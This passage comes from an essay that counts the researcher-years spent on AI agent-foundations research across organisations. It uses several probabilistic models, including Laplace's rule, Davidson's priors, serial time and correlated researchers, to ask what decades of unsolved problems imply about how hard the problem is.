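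Google DeepMind is a bigger gap in the evidence. The June 2026 forum post *PSA* mentioned agent foundations work there but gave no headcount. Google DeepMind's safety teams include a Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal models to determine what an agent has an incentive to do. In 2023, four to eight full-time people worked on this line of research, depending on how one counts doctoral students who worked on it part-time, and some of them were outside Google DeepMind. The broad count includes four people a year since 2020, or 28 researcher-years. The narrow count includes one person since 2023, which is little more than a placeholder.

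The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a boundary case. Its theorists want to predict how a neural network will behave by reasoning about its internal workings, at least as accurately as they could by running it on a sample of inputs. This is close to the Rube Goldberg machine puzzle, but ARC studies trained networks and plans to apply its methods to language models. With four FTEs since 2021, ARC adds about 22 researcher-years to the broad count. Someone who considers uncertainty about mathematical facts the core of agent foundations could reasonably include those years in the narrow count too, which would raise it by almost a quarter.

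Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch of Sequent, since renamed Resolution, a nonprofit formed by researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and the alignment startup Timaeus. In its launch announcement, the group listed agent foundations among the areas it was excited about, said it planned to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, and wrote that no large alignment organisation with a theory focus yet existed.

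The money for this is already there. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* described a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The base alone is more than twice what MIRI spent from 2014 to mid-2024. But agent foundations is only one of Resolution's many interests, much of the grant will pay for computing, and Resolution's first researchers came from existing teams. Resolution therefore adds at most one researcher-year to the broad count for 2026, though a count made in 2028 could be very different.

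### Why the 2026 dispute doesn't change the count

*PSA* and a reply to it counted different things, so the reply's estimate that a few hundred people were already doing direct alignment work does not necessarily mean the totals here are far too low. *PSA* named only ARC, probably Sequent, and parts of Google DeepMind, and its list ended with two question marks. It started as a quick response to someone who had assumed that a large fraction of the safety community was working directly on superintelligence.

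The reply's count of a few hundred included people who study how to supervise AI systems on difficult tasks, how training generalises, and what happens inside neural networks. The argument for including them was that many lessons from their work will probably still matter for more powerful systems. Another commenter asked why ARC's speculative work on understanding networks should count when similar work on today's models did not. That complaint about *PSA* is fair. *PSA* conceded in an edit that its original title was "unnecessarily provocative" and that its writers had no firm view on where to draw the line.

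Wherever one draws the line, few of those several hundred people work on how an ideal agent should reason or decide, so they would add very little to either count of agent foundations. The reply does give a good reason to think that alignment as a whole is less neglected than *PSA* suggested.

### How much academic work to include

Some academics work directly on the field's problems. Arb Research listed a paper by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter on how a standard mathematical model of an ideal agent fails when the agent is part of its own environment. In 2023, about three people, mostly at universities, worked full-time on formal models of how very capable agents would behave. The broad count includes three such academics a year since 2017, or 30 researcher-years.

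The broad total excludes general work in decision theory, logic and learning theory. If 500 full-time academics worldwide worked on the parts of these subjects nearest to agent foundations, they would have done 7,000 researcher-years of work from 2013 to 2026. Including 1% of that would raise the total from 280 to 350, and including 5% would raise it to 630.

There is no agreed way to choose the percentage. One rough model of academic AI research treated it as 80% less useful per unit than work aimed at alignment. With that discount, the 7,000 academic years would count as 1,400 and the broad total would be 1,680. A reader of the model thought researchers who didn't have AI risk in mind might be only 10% less useful, or as much as 98% less. That would put the total anywhere from 420 to almost 6,600, a range too wide to be useful.

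It seems better to leave this work out. A theorem about learning algorithms may become a tool for agent foundations, as Gödel's theorems did even though he was not working on AI successors. Counting the years behind every tool would inflate the total for any other scientific problem too. The exclusion may become harder to defend as more academics deliberately take up alignment. UK AISI, the government institute from which some of Resolution's founders came, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for its first round of alignment grants and funded 60 projects in fields including mathematics and learning theory.

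### The combined total

The table covers work up to the end of 2026, except where a group closed or the evidence stops earlier.

| Group | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 40.5 | 91.5 |
| CORAL | 14 | 20 |
| Dovetail | 7 | 15 |
| Orthogonal | 3 | 6 |
| Wentworth, Lorell and collaborators | 11 | 15 |
| Former MIRI team, from July 2024 | 5 | 10 |
| Other independent researchers | 10 | 38 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 0 | 10 |
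| Google DeepMind and causal incentives | 4 | 28 |
| ARC | 0 | 22 |
| Resolution | 0 | 1 |
| Academics working directly on the problems | 0 | 30 |
| Associates already in MIRI's total | 0 | −6.5 |
| Total | 94.5 | 280 |

A reasonable range for the narrow count is 70 to 125 researcher-years. The low end assumes that MIRI's later team had three members and that the outside figures are a third too high, and the high end assumes a team of six and outside figures a third too low. The narrow count includes 12 outside researchers for 2025. As a check, Arb Research named 15 people that year under agent foundations, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda, not all of whom worked full time.

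The broad count ranges from 200 to 330 researcher-years. Leaving out ARC, Google DeepMind and the academics gives 200. Counting MIRI's private programme in full and using the higher 2023 estimate for causal incentives gives about 330. Excluding general academic theory is the assumption that matters most, because including even a twentieth of it would more than double the broad total.

About 47 of the 54 outside researcher-years in the narrow count fall in 2022 or later. This is partly because the surveys cover those years better, but CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal also did most or all of their work then. When MIRI parted with its team in June 2024, the narrow total, including MIRI, was only about 66 researcher-years.

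## What an unsolved problem shows after a given amount of work

The narrow count is about 95 researcher-years, rounded here to 100. A problem that is still open after that much work should look harder than it did at the start, because some of the easier possibilities have been ruled out. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief given new evidence, determines how much harder. The more likely a hypothesis made failure, the more failure supports it. Failure after 100 researcher-years therefore counts heavily against the idea that the problem needed only 20, but it barely distinguishes between requirements far above 100. The rest of the estimate depends on the prior, which is what a person believed before the work began.

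### Difficulty spread over powers of ten

Owen Cotton-Barratt's Oxford lecture *Prioritising under uncertainty* (2014) was about problems whose difficulty nobody knows even roughly. A companion post from the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, gives as examples nuclear fusion, the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values.

Cotton-Barratt treats difficulty as a threshold. Nothing happens until people have spent a certain amount of resources on the problem, and then they solve it completely. The model ignores luck and differences between researchers, which Cotton-Barratt didn't expect to matter much. It suits people so unsure of the threshold that they would give at most about a 30% chance that it lies between any given amount and ten times that amount.

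Someone in this position might think a problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. Each range then has a 25% probability, and the median is 1,000. After 100 researcher-years without a solution, the range from 10 to 100 is ruled out, the other three have a one-third probability each, and the median rises to about 3,200. After 1,000 researcher-years without a solution, only two ranges remain and the median is 10,000.

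| Failed researcher-years | Median difficulty | Chance that difficulty exceeds 10,000 | Chance that doubling the effort brings success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 25% | – |
| 100 | 3,200 | 33% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 15% |

The median here is the square root of the lowest remaining value times the highest, so √(100 × 100,000), or about 3,200. Failure therefore multiplies the median by the square root of the effort divided by the original lower limit, in this case √(100/10), or about 3.2. This factor depends heavily on the lower limit but not on the upper one. Someone who had thought one researcher-year might be enough should multiply their median by 10, while someone who had thought the problem would take at least 100 should not change theirs.

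Before any work began, this prior gave a 75% chance that 100 researcher-years would not be enough to solve the problem. Failure at that point was the expected result, and it would also have happened if the problem needed exactly the original 1,000. So the rise from 1,000 to 3,200 does not show that the problem turned out to be unusually hard.

In the table, the chance of success from doubling the effort rises only because the ceiling of 100,000 gets nearer, and nobody has evidence for that ceiling. A Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail and no upper end, gives every doubling the same chance. In a 2013 paper published by MIRI, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen used this distribution to estimate when people would have a clear idea of how much work artificial general intelligence still needed. After 100 researcher-years of failure, the median total is about 9,600 researcher-years if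 each doubling has a 10% chance of success, and 200 if each has a 50% chance. The estimates differ only because of the chance assigned to each doubling, which someone has to choose beforehand. Cotton-Barratt suggested estimating this chance from a very broad class of problems that people have already solved.

### A constant chance in each researcher-year

The threshold model does not account for luck. Suppose instead that every researcher-year has the same small chance of producing the solution. A problem that takes 300 researcher-years on average has a 1 in 300 chance of being solved in each one, so the chance that it is still open after 100 is e^(−100/300), or 72%. For a problem that takes 10,000 on average, the chance is 99%. Failure after 100 researcher-years is therefore about 1.4 times as likely for the harder problem. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now put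 only 58% on the harder one.

After 1,000 researcher-years, the evidence is much stronger. The easier problem would still be open 3.6% of the time and the harder one 90% of the time, so a problem that remains open is evidence for the harder one by about 25 to 1. If the two were equally likely at the start, the probability of the harder one rises to 96%. At 280 researcher-years, the broad count, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1.

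A hundred researcher-years without a solution can still show that a problem isn't small, but can't distinguish a large problem from an enormous one. If the easier problem took only 30 years on average, the ratio after 100 years would be about 28 to 1. If it took 3,000, the ratio would be 1.02 to 1, and even 1,000 years of work would raise it to only about 1.3 to 1.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides some evidence on whether a constant chance is realistic. It uses a collection of notable conjectures from Wikipedia and the dates when people posed and resolved them. The share still open falls by half about every 117 years, so an open conjecture has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. Bergal warned of several biases. For example, people may remember old conjectures mainly because someone solved them, and especially hard ones may be more famous.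 The data also stop in 2020, before AI systems began to solve such problems.

However, Bergal's figures are for calendar years, and far more mathematics is done in a year now than in 1850. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, pointed out that the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially while the share of conjectures proved each year has stayed roughly constant. This suggests that each doubling of effort has about the same chance of success, which is closer to Cotton-Barratt's model than to a fixed chance per researcher-year.

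### Laplace's rule and its starting assumption

In practice nobody knows the yearly chance. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates it from the record of past successes and failures alone. As Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains, the rule assumes that we have no prior reason to favor one frequency of success over another. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is then 1/(n + 2), as if one success and one failure had happened before anyone started counting.

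Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), he took the sun to have risen 1,826,213 times, which gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it won't rise tomorrow. He added that this figure holds only for someone who knows nothing else about why the sun rises. Without that caveat, the rule gives silly answers, such as an 11/12 chance that a ten-year-old lives another year and an 81/82 chance that an eighty-year-old does.

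If each researcher-year is a trial, then after 100 failures the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 102. If that year also fails, the chance drops to 1 in 103. The chance that all of the next 100 fail is 101/102 × 102/103 × … × 200/201, which simplifies to 101/201, so the chance of success in the next 100 researcher-years is about 50%.

This is weak encouragement for anyone who wants to fund more agent foundations, because the rule starts from an absurd assumption. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first researcher-year and a 99% chance within the first hundred. Someone who believed that in 2013 should be very surprised that the problem is still unsolved.

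Davidson (2021) ran into this flaw when using the rule to forecast artificial general intelligence for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson fixed it by choosing the chance of success on the first trial separately, using common sense and the record of comparable projects. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). Davidson called v the number of virtual successes, and it is larger the more firmly one holds the initial estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

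With v still at 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). The table applies this formula to 100 researcher-years.

| Chance in the first researcher-year | Chance of success in the first 100, before any work | Chance of success in the next 100, after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 99% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 in 300 | 25% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 8% |
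| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |

The more pessimistic someone was at the start, the less failure changes their view. A person who now gives agent foundations a 1% chance of success over the next 100 researcher-years may be right, but they didn't get that estimate from 100 researcher-years of failure. They either held it from the start or based it on other evidence, such as how far the partial results went. Davidson similarly concluded that decades without artificial general intelligence were not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036, and that a very low estimate required expecting, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

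The choice of v matters less unless v is extreme. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1 in 100, then 100 failures lower it to 1 in 200 when v is 1, to 1 in 1,100 when v is 0.1, and to 1 in 110 when v is 10. Davidson considered a v of 1 the most reasonable and favoured values between 0.5 and 1.

Finding a defensible first-trial chance is harder. Davidson estimated it at 1 in 170 from the mathematical conjectures and at about 1 in 300 from ambitious goals of whole scientific fields, both per calendar year of a field's work. If an average of ten people worked on a conjecture each year, 1 in 170 would become 1 in 1,700 per researcher-year, and the chance of success within the first 100 researcher-years would be under 6%. The figure of ten is invented, but any realistic number would move the estimate towards the lower rows of the table.

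### What counts as a trial

The estimate also depends on how much work counts as one trial. Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of success in the next 100 researcher-years if the past 100 count as one failed trial, and 48% if they count as ten. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) showed how to remove this dependence in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. After a period T without success, their formula puts the chance of no success in a further period t at 1/(1 + t/T). When the two periods are equal, that chance is 50%, however finely they are divided. They warned, though, that the formula is too optimistic when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the record so far is short, which describes agent foundations well.

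Davidson preferred to define a trial as a 1% increase in total research effort so far, rather than as one researcher-year. This choice is based on an economic model in which annual progress is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the existing level of technology raised to a power φ. If φ is below 1, a 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by about 1/(1 − φ)%. If each such rise has the same chance of bringing the breakthrough, going from 50 to 100 researcher-years is as likely to bring it as going from 500 to 1,000.

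Under this definition, going from 10 researcher-years to 100 counts as about 231 trials, and from 100 to 200 as another 70. Laplace's rule then gives a 23% chance of success in the next 100 researcher-years, less than half the earlier figure. If the count starts from one researcher-year instead of ten, the chance is 13%.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a plain-language explanation of Davidson's framework, rejected the whole approach because they saw no clear-cut "first trial" in research, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson had already answered this in the original report, arguing that nobody has to believe research literally consists of separate trials, because the framework amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort needed, and one can judge that distribution directly. That seems right,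 but it doesn't help anyone choose the distribution, and the table shows that the result depends mostly on that choice.

### Ability and difficulty together

So far we have assumed that every researcher is equally able. Suppose instead that the yearly chance of success is ability divided by difficulty, where ability is 1 for a researcher of some reference standard and difficulty is the average number of years such a researcher would need. The yearly chance is then 1 in 1,000 both for a group with ability 0.1 working on a 100-year problem and for a group with ability 1 working on a 1,000-year problem. Both groups have the same chance of failing after any number of years, so we can't distinguish the two cases from a record of failure, however long.

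The next table starts with four equally likely combinations and updates them on failure.

| Ability | Difficulty | Yearly chance | At the start | After 100 failed years | After 1,000 failed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 29% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 25% | 29% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 31% | 55% |

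After 100 years of failure, the chance that the problem is the hard one has risen from 50% to 60%, and so has the chance that ability is low. But the probabilities in the two middle rows are still exactly equal, so the failure gives no reason to blame the problem rather than the people, or the reverse.

Other evidence about the researchers' ability changes this. If their earlier careers proved that their ability was 1, the chance that the problem is the hard one would be 71% after 100 failed years. If their careers proved it was 0.1, the chance would be only 52%, because such a group would probably have failed at either problem. So the argument from slow progress to difficulty depends on its first premise, that talented people worked on agent foundations, and the evidence for that premise has to come from something other than the field's progress.

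One way to separate a solver's ability from a problem's difficulty is to give the problem to a different solver. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers described two problems he had spent considerable time on that the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro then solved, each on its first attempt. Until then, his lack of success was compatible with the problems being out of reach for everyone. Two anecdotes are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that one solver's failure is weak evidence about the next solver's chances.

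In a discussion under the 2022 forum post on tractability, one commenter imagined a high-school student facing various mathematical tasks. Squaring an eighteen-digit number by hand might take 10 hours, a typical olympiad question 100 hours of study, and a really tough research question 20,000 hours. Someone then suggested that a student who has spent 100 hours on an unfamiliar problem without success has more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, even if it looks very hard. The objection was that the chance may well be below 1% for a student who has tried every tool they know and cannot learn new ones. On this view, the yearly chance of a solution is not constant but falls sharply when people run out of ideas.

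### Flawed approaches

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this possibility formally. A solver tries approaches without knowing which are valid and which are flawed. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at a steady rate that is higher if the problem is easy.

Suppose an approach has an even chance of being valid. With a valid approach, an easy problem takes 100 years of work on average and a hard one takes 1,000, and both kinds are equally likely at the start. After 100 years of failure with the approach, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 58%, and after 250 years it reaches 62%. It then falls to 58% after 1,000 years and back to 50% after 5,000. By then the approach is almost certainly flawed, and work on a flawed approach fails whether the problem is easy or hard. After a certain point, further failure with the same approach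 is evidence about the approach, and we learn less and less from it about the problem.

Wu also derived the best strategy for such a solver, which is to alternate between new approaches and old ones. When a second approach fails, the problem starts to look hard, which makes it more likely that the first approach was sound and needed more time. This is a reason to be cautious about permanently abandoning a line of research after one long attempt. But Wu's solver can always think of another approach with a fixed amount of effort, and real researchers may not be able to. The tractability post quotes Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because "we do not have an attack". Without a workable approach, even a tenfold increase in effort may achieve very little.

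### Problems without a solution

Most of these calculations also assume that a solution exists. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to success never coming, no matter how many trials fail. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, traced the standard correction to a 1932 paper by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who assigned some prior probability to a rule without exceptions, which in research would be that every attempt fails.

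If we start with a 50% chance that the problem is impossible and apply Laplace's rule otherwise, 100 failures raise the chance of impossibility to 101/102, or 99%. The chance of success in the next 100 researcher-years falls from about 50% to 0.5%. As before, this happens because Laplace's rule made early success so likely that the failures are hard to explain unless the problem is impossible.

If a problem has a 10% initial chance of being impossible, and Laplace's rule gives the chance of success if it is solvable, then 100 failures raise the 10% to 92%. With a more sensible prior, in which a solvable problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being solved in the first year, they raise it only to 11%. In the central estimate, Davidson gave a 10% initial weight to artificial general intelligence being impossible, and found that this lowered the forecast only slightly. When a reader asked how long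 one should practise a spell from Harry Potter, Cotton-Barratt recommended multiplying the value of the work by the probability that the task is possible.

Whether work on an impossible goal is futile depends on how people state the question. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about distances between points, known as the unit distance problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had found a counterexample. Nobody could have proved the conjecture, so failed attempts didn't measure how hard a proof would be. But the counterexample did settle whether the conjecture was true. Similarly, agent foundations may include goals that nobody can reach as stated, such as an agent that proves the soundness of an equally strong successor. A proof that a goal is unreachable would solve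 the problem if the task was to find out what is possible, but not if the task was to build the agent.

### Unclear and composite problems

Cotton-Barratt's condition for applying the rule for learning from failure is that we would have been able to recognise success. Mathematicians would recognise a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, but it is much less clear what everyone would accept as the right account of decisions involving imperfect copies, since part of the problem is to say what counts as a copy. A problem can therefore stay "unsolved" partly because researchers disagree about what a solution would be.

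One commenter on the tractability post argued that this vagueness is itself a reason to think alignment especially hard, because researchers had to build a new field before they could use it. That is fair, and the years spent working out how to state a problem properly should count toward its total. But those years are weak evidence of how long the problem will take to solve once researchers can state it.

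Agent foundations is also a collection of problems, so each has received less work than the total. If researchers divide 100 years equally among five unrelated problems, each gets 20, and in the powers-of-ten example the median for each rises only from 1,000 to about 1,400. If the five problems share a single obstacle, all 100 years count as work on that obstacle. Cotton-Barratt noted that one part of a question can account for nearly all of its difficulty, so solving the other parts may bring a full solution only slightly closer.

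If a problem has to be solved in sequential steps, early failure is weaker evidence of difficulty and prolonged failure is stronger evidence. Suppose the problems in the earlier comparison, which take 300 and 10,000 years on average, each consist of three equal steps. After 100 years, failure favours the harder problem by only 1.09 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 before, because hardly anyone would have finished all three steps by then. After 1,000 years, it favours the harder problem by about 360 to 1, compared with 25 to 1. Davidson found that models with several steps gave lower chances of success in the early decades but later came within a factor of two of the simple model, provided that nobody knew how many steps remained. If agent foundations works like this, its first 100 researcher-years are even weaker evidence of great difficulty than the simple model suggests, but another 900 without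 success would be far stronger evidence than that model suggests.

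## Whether researcher-years can be added together

A hundred researcher-years of agent foundations probably amounted to far fewer than 100 separate attempts. In the constant-chance calculations, every year of work had the same chance of success, no matter who did it or when. On that assumption, ten people working for ten years are as likely to succeed as one person working for a hundred. But some research may need a long stretch of calendar time that extra people can't shorten, and people who start from the same mistaken assumption tend to fail together. Either effect would make the lack of a solution weaker evidence that the problems are hard. If the research needs calendar time, it is also less plausible to blame the lack of a solution on having too few people.

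Some years of work also yield more than others. A reply to *How hard a problem is alignment*, a forum post that tried to quantify that difficulty, argued that a year of research achieves more in the 2020s than it did in the 1800s, because results spread faster, tools are better, and alignment experiments are now cheap. Cheap experiments help agent foundations less, since most of its work is theory. The reply added that a few people get most of the publications and citations. This uneven output matters more, because if one person in a field of 15 produces half of its results, that person's departure halves the output but cuts the headcount by only 7%.

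### Soares on why researchers don't "stack"

Soares thinks alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that making a team of highly skilled people four times larger wouldn't let them finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a newcomer with enough vision to lead research starts a new direction instead of speeding up an old one. He gave five examples: Yudkowsky, Wentworth, Kosoy, Adam Shimi and Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. He saw no synergy between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes, and didn't think the other three had sped up anyone else's.

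A leading researcher occasionally finds one or two people who see the problem the same way, as Soares thought Kosoy had with Alex Appel. Soares guessed that with such partners and good operational support, a leader might go about twice as fast. If that takes four helpers, five researcher-years produce only as much progress as the leader would make alone in two.

His explanation is that the space of possible approaches is enormous, and most people can't make progress without an intuition to guide them. Such intuitions are rare and seldom lead people to the same approach. He had tried several ways to get leading researchers to pursue one direction together, and all had failed, though he allowed someone else might succeed. This is useful testimony from someone who ran such an organisation, but he didn't describe the attempts, so it is hard to tell how good they were.

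Some who replied to him blamed the researchers' habits. One pointed out that inventing your own formalism is more fun than reading the literature and wins more approval on the forums where much of this work appears. Academic journals force people to build on earlier work. Another thought a good researcher should expect to fail at coordinating teams, because management is a separate skill. If they are right, a better-organised field could have achieved more in the same hundred researcher-years.

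Researcher-years may also stack in a way that Soares's test misses. Each abandoned line of research helps map the problem, so the next person wastes less time on the obvious ideas. This benefit goes to people who haven't started yet, so looking for cooperation between established leaders wouldn't reveal it.

### A toy model with 30 years of serial time

Serial time is the calendar time a line of research needs no matter how many people work on it, because each step depends on the one before. Soares illustrated it with what he called a "crappy toy model", in which every leading researcher has an approach that will eventually work, but only after 30 years of study.

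Suppose a problem takes one researcher 30 years to solve, and that researcher had started in 2013. The solution would arrive in 2043. If 14 others had also started in 2013, each on a different approach, the solution would still arrive the same year, but the field would have spent 450 researcher-years on the problem instead of 30. By 2024, the 15 researchers would have put in 165 researcher-years without solving it. Helpers who doubled everyone's speed from the start would bring the date forward to 2028.

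Soares knew that real approaches differ in length, so extra people should save at least a little time. One reply replaced the fixed 30 years with a constant chance of success each year, so that an approach takes 30 years on average. Fifteen researchers working separately would then need only two years on average, the same as if they had all joined one project. The table adds an intermediate case, where the lengths are spread evenly between 10 and 50 years and the average wait for n researchers is 10 + 40/(n + 1) years.

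| Researchers starting together | Every approach takes 30 years | Approaches take 10 to 50 years | Constant yearly chance, 30 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 5 | 30 years | 16.7 years | 6 years |
| 15 | 30 years | 12.5 years | 2 years |
| 150 | 30 years | 10.3 years | 0.2 years |

Suppose 15 people have worked for ten years without success. If the chance of success per researcher-year is constant and the problem takes an average of 30 researcher-years, the probability of this is e^(−150/30), or less than 1%, so anyone who expected that average should conclude that the problem is much harder than they thought. In the other two cases, failure was certain at that point, so it gives no one a reason to change their mind.

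A constant yearly chance of success can't be right for very large groups. It implies that 150 people would finish in about ten weeks, which is hardly enough time to learn the background. So the work surely takes some minimum time. But nothing supports a minimum of 30 years in particular, and several people who replied to Soares expected some approaches to succeed much sooner.

The closest thing to evidence for a figure of that size came from a commenter who agreed with him and thought new fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to mature. In the commenter's view, the founders' ideas are so compelling that the first recruits mostly add details to them, and another 20 to 30 years pass before a younger generation develops serious criticisms or finds common ground between rival founders. The commenter put the age of AI alignment at 10 to 15 years and expected it to need at least another 25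 to 35, though subtracting its age from 30 to 40 years gives 15 to 30. By the 30-to-40-year estimate, agent foundations would mature between 2043 and 2053 if counted from 2013.

The commenter couldn't think of any group that had sped this process up, but didn't name any fields that had gone through it. The figure is one observer's impression of academic life. It also describes how long scholars take to replace one another, which may have little to do with how long a proof takes to find. Soares's related point seems stronger to me than the figure. He suggested that only people who grew up with the failures of earlier approaches may be able to see the right one.

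If serial time matters this much, the small headcount explains less than it seems to. Going from 15 researchers to 150 saves just over two years in the middle case and none in Soares's. Anyone who says that agent foundations failed because it had only a few dozen people is assuming that a few hundred would have done much better, and they might not have. The argument from slow progress is still weak, because eleven years may have been too short. But the remedy is different, since hiring more theorists can't replace decades of work, whereas delaying advanced AI could provide the time for it.

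Measuring difficulty in researcher-years also ignores whether the work can be done in parallel. A problem that needs 30 researcher-years in strict sequence is tiny by that measure, but it would take too long for anyone who expects artificial general intelligence within nine years, even with unlimited money.

### Ten to twenty lines of attack

A commenter under MIRI's 2024 update guessed that 10 to 20 people had formed original approaches to alignment, but didn't explain how they arrived at that number. The guess covers alignment as a whole, so the figure for agent foundations must be lower. It is compatible with the figure of a few hundred people in a reply to *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, because most people in any field extend research that somebody else began.

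Many of the 10 to 20 shared a basic picture of the problem. The commenter admired Yudkowsky's Sequences but suspected that the essays had got some key parts of that picture wrong. They feared that MIRI was treating its own picture as correct and concluding from its lack of progress that further effort was doomed. They thought alignment might be solved, or at least become much less confusing, within ten years. They wanted more people working from different starting points and were uneasy about the move towards policy and existing agendas. They didn't say which of Yudkowsky's assumptions they thought were wrong, so their diagnosis is hard to check.

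Their comparison with nineteenth-century physics was about the search for the ether. Physicists of the time thought that light, like sound, needed a medium to travel through. They called it the ether, and spent decades trying to detect the Earth's motion through it. According to the commenter, they were so committed to absolute rest that they missed special relativity, which doesn't need it. Lorentz and Poincaré didn't give up absolute rest even after Einstein had published. We would learn very little about how hard relativity was to find by counting the physicists who looked for the ether, because hardly any of them were looking in the right place.

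Physicists meant quite different things by "ether", so they shared less than the comparison suggests. Their work was also useful, because the failure to detect any motion through the ether became evidence for relativity, and Lorentz's equations are still part of that theory. If agent foundations rests on a similar mistaken assumption, some of its hundred researcher-years may still turn out to have been useful in the same way.

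*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives the example of astronomers who had settled by about 500 CE on the view that the Sun goes around the Earth. That consensus lasted until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter through his telescope. The page warns that mistakes about superintelligence would be lethal, so people could not safely stay wrong for that long. The example also matters for headcounts, because eleven centuries of additional astronomers did less to overturn the shared assumption than one new instrument did, and a field made up mostly of theory has few chances to discover its errors through an instrument.

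Leading researchers can be too different to help one another, as Soares complains, and still be too similar to count as separate attempts, as the commenter complains. The ether physicists built different apparatus and defended different theories, but nearly all of them assumed that there was an ether. Likewise, Kosoy's learning theory and Wentworth's natural abstractions have little mathematics in common, but both assume that a general theory of agents will apply to the AI systems people actually build, and both will fail if it doesn't.

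### What shared assumptions do to the count

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for samples whose members resemble one another, such as pupils from the same school. If each pair in a group of n has a correlation of r, the group gives as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent members would. Correlation here runs from 0, where knowing one result doesn't help predict another, to 1, where the results always match. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is inversely proportional to n when the results are independent and shrinks much more slowly as n grows when they aren't.

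With a correlation of 0.5, 15 researchers (the middle of the commenter's range) are equivalent to 15/(1 + 14 × 0.5) = 15/8, or about two, independent researchers. The 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and the field has no successes to measure it from because its central problems are all still open.

| Correlation | What 15 researchers are worth | What 150 researchers are worth |
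|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, hiring ten times as many people with the same outlook adds almost nothing. Reducing the correlation to 0.25 among the original 15 adds the equivalent of more than one independent researcher. So if the commenter is right about the shared picture, they are also right to ask for different starting points and not just more staff.

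The formula is about averages, whereas a field needs only one person to succeed, but calculating the chance that at least one person succeeds gives nearly the same answer. Suppose each of 15 researchers has a 10% chance of solving the problem over a career. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%. Now suppose they all rely on one assumption, which has an 18% chance of being true, and each has a 55% chance of success if it is true and none if it is false. Each researcher's overall chance is still 10%, and the correlation between any two is 0.5, but the probability that at least one succeeds falls to 18%, about the same as for two independent researchers.

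Correlation between researchers' results makes their failure weaker evidence of difficulty. On a harder problem than the one above, each researcher might have only a 1% chance of success. If the 15 are independent, all of them fail 21% of the time on the easier problem and 86% of the time on the harder one, so failure is about 4 times as likely on the harder one. With a correlation of 0.5 on both problems, the figures are 82% and 98%, a ratio of only 1.2. Someone who began with even odds between the two and then saw all 15 fail would put the probability of the harder problem at 81% if the researchers were independent, and at about 55% if they were correlated.

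A cruder estimate applies the same discount to the whole narrow count, reducing a hundred researcher-years to about 12. Failure is then 1.04 times as likely for a problem that takes 10,000 years on average as for one that takes 300, down from 1.4 times.

A defender of the argument from slow progress could answer that a mistake everyone makes is part of what makes a problem hard. That depends on where the mistake comes from. If people with unrelated training make it independently, the problem is misleading, and the time needed to get past the mistake counts toward its difficulty. If they picked it up from the same essays and the same employer, another group might never make it. MIRI recruited through the Sequences and wanted theorists who shared its research taste, so any mistake its researchers shared could easily have come from how they were hired.

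## What the work produced and what its pace suggests

So far we have used only one fact about the results, that the central problems are still open. But the researchers also published what they found along the way, and the argument from slow progress is strongest when it uses those findings. If five people dig two metres of tunnel in a month, we can work out how much one person digs in a year and estimate when they will finish, even though the crew is small. Likewise, someone can accept that a hundred researcher-years is a small effort and still think those years produced too little for problems of ordinary difficulty.

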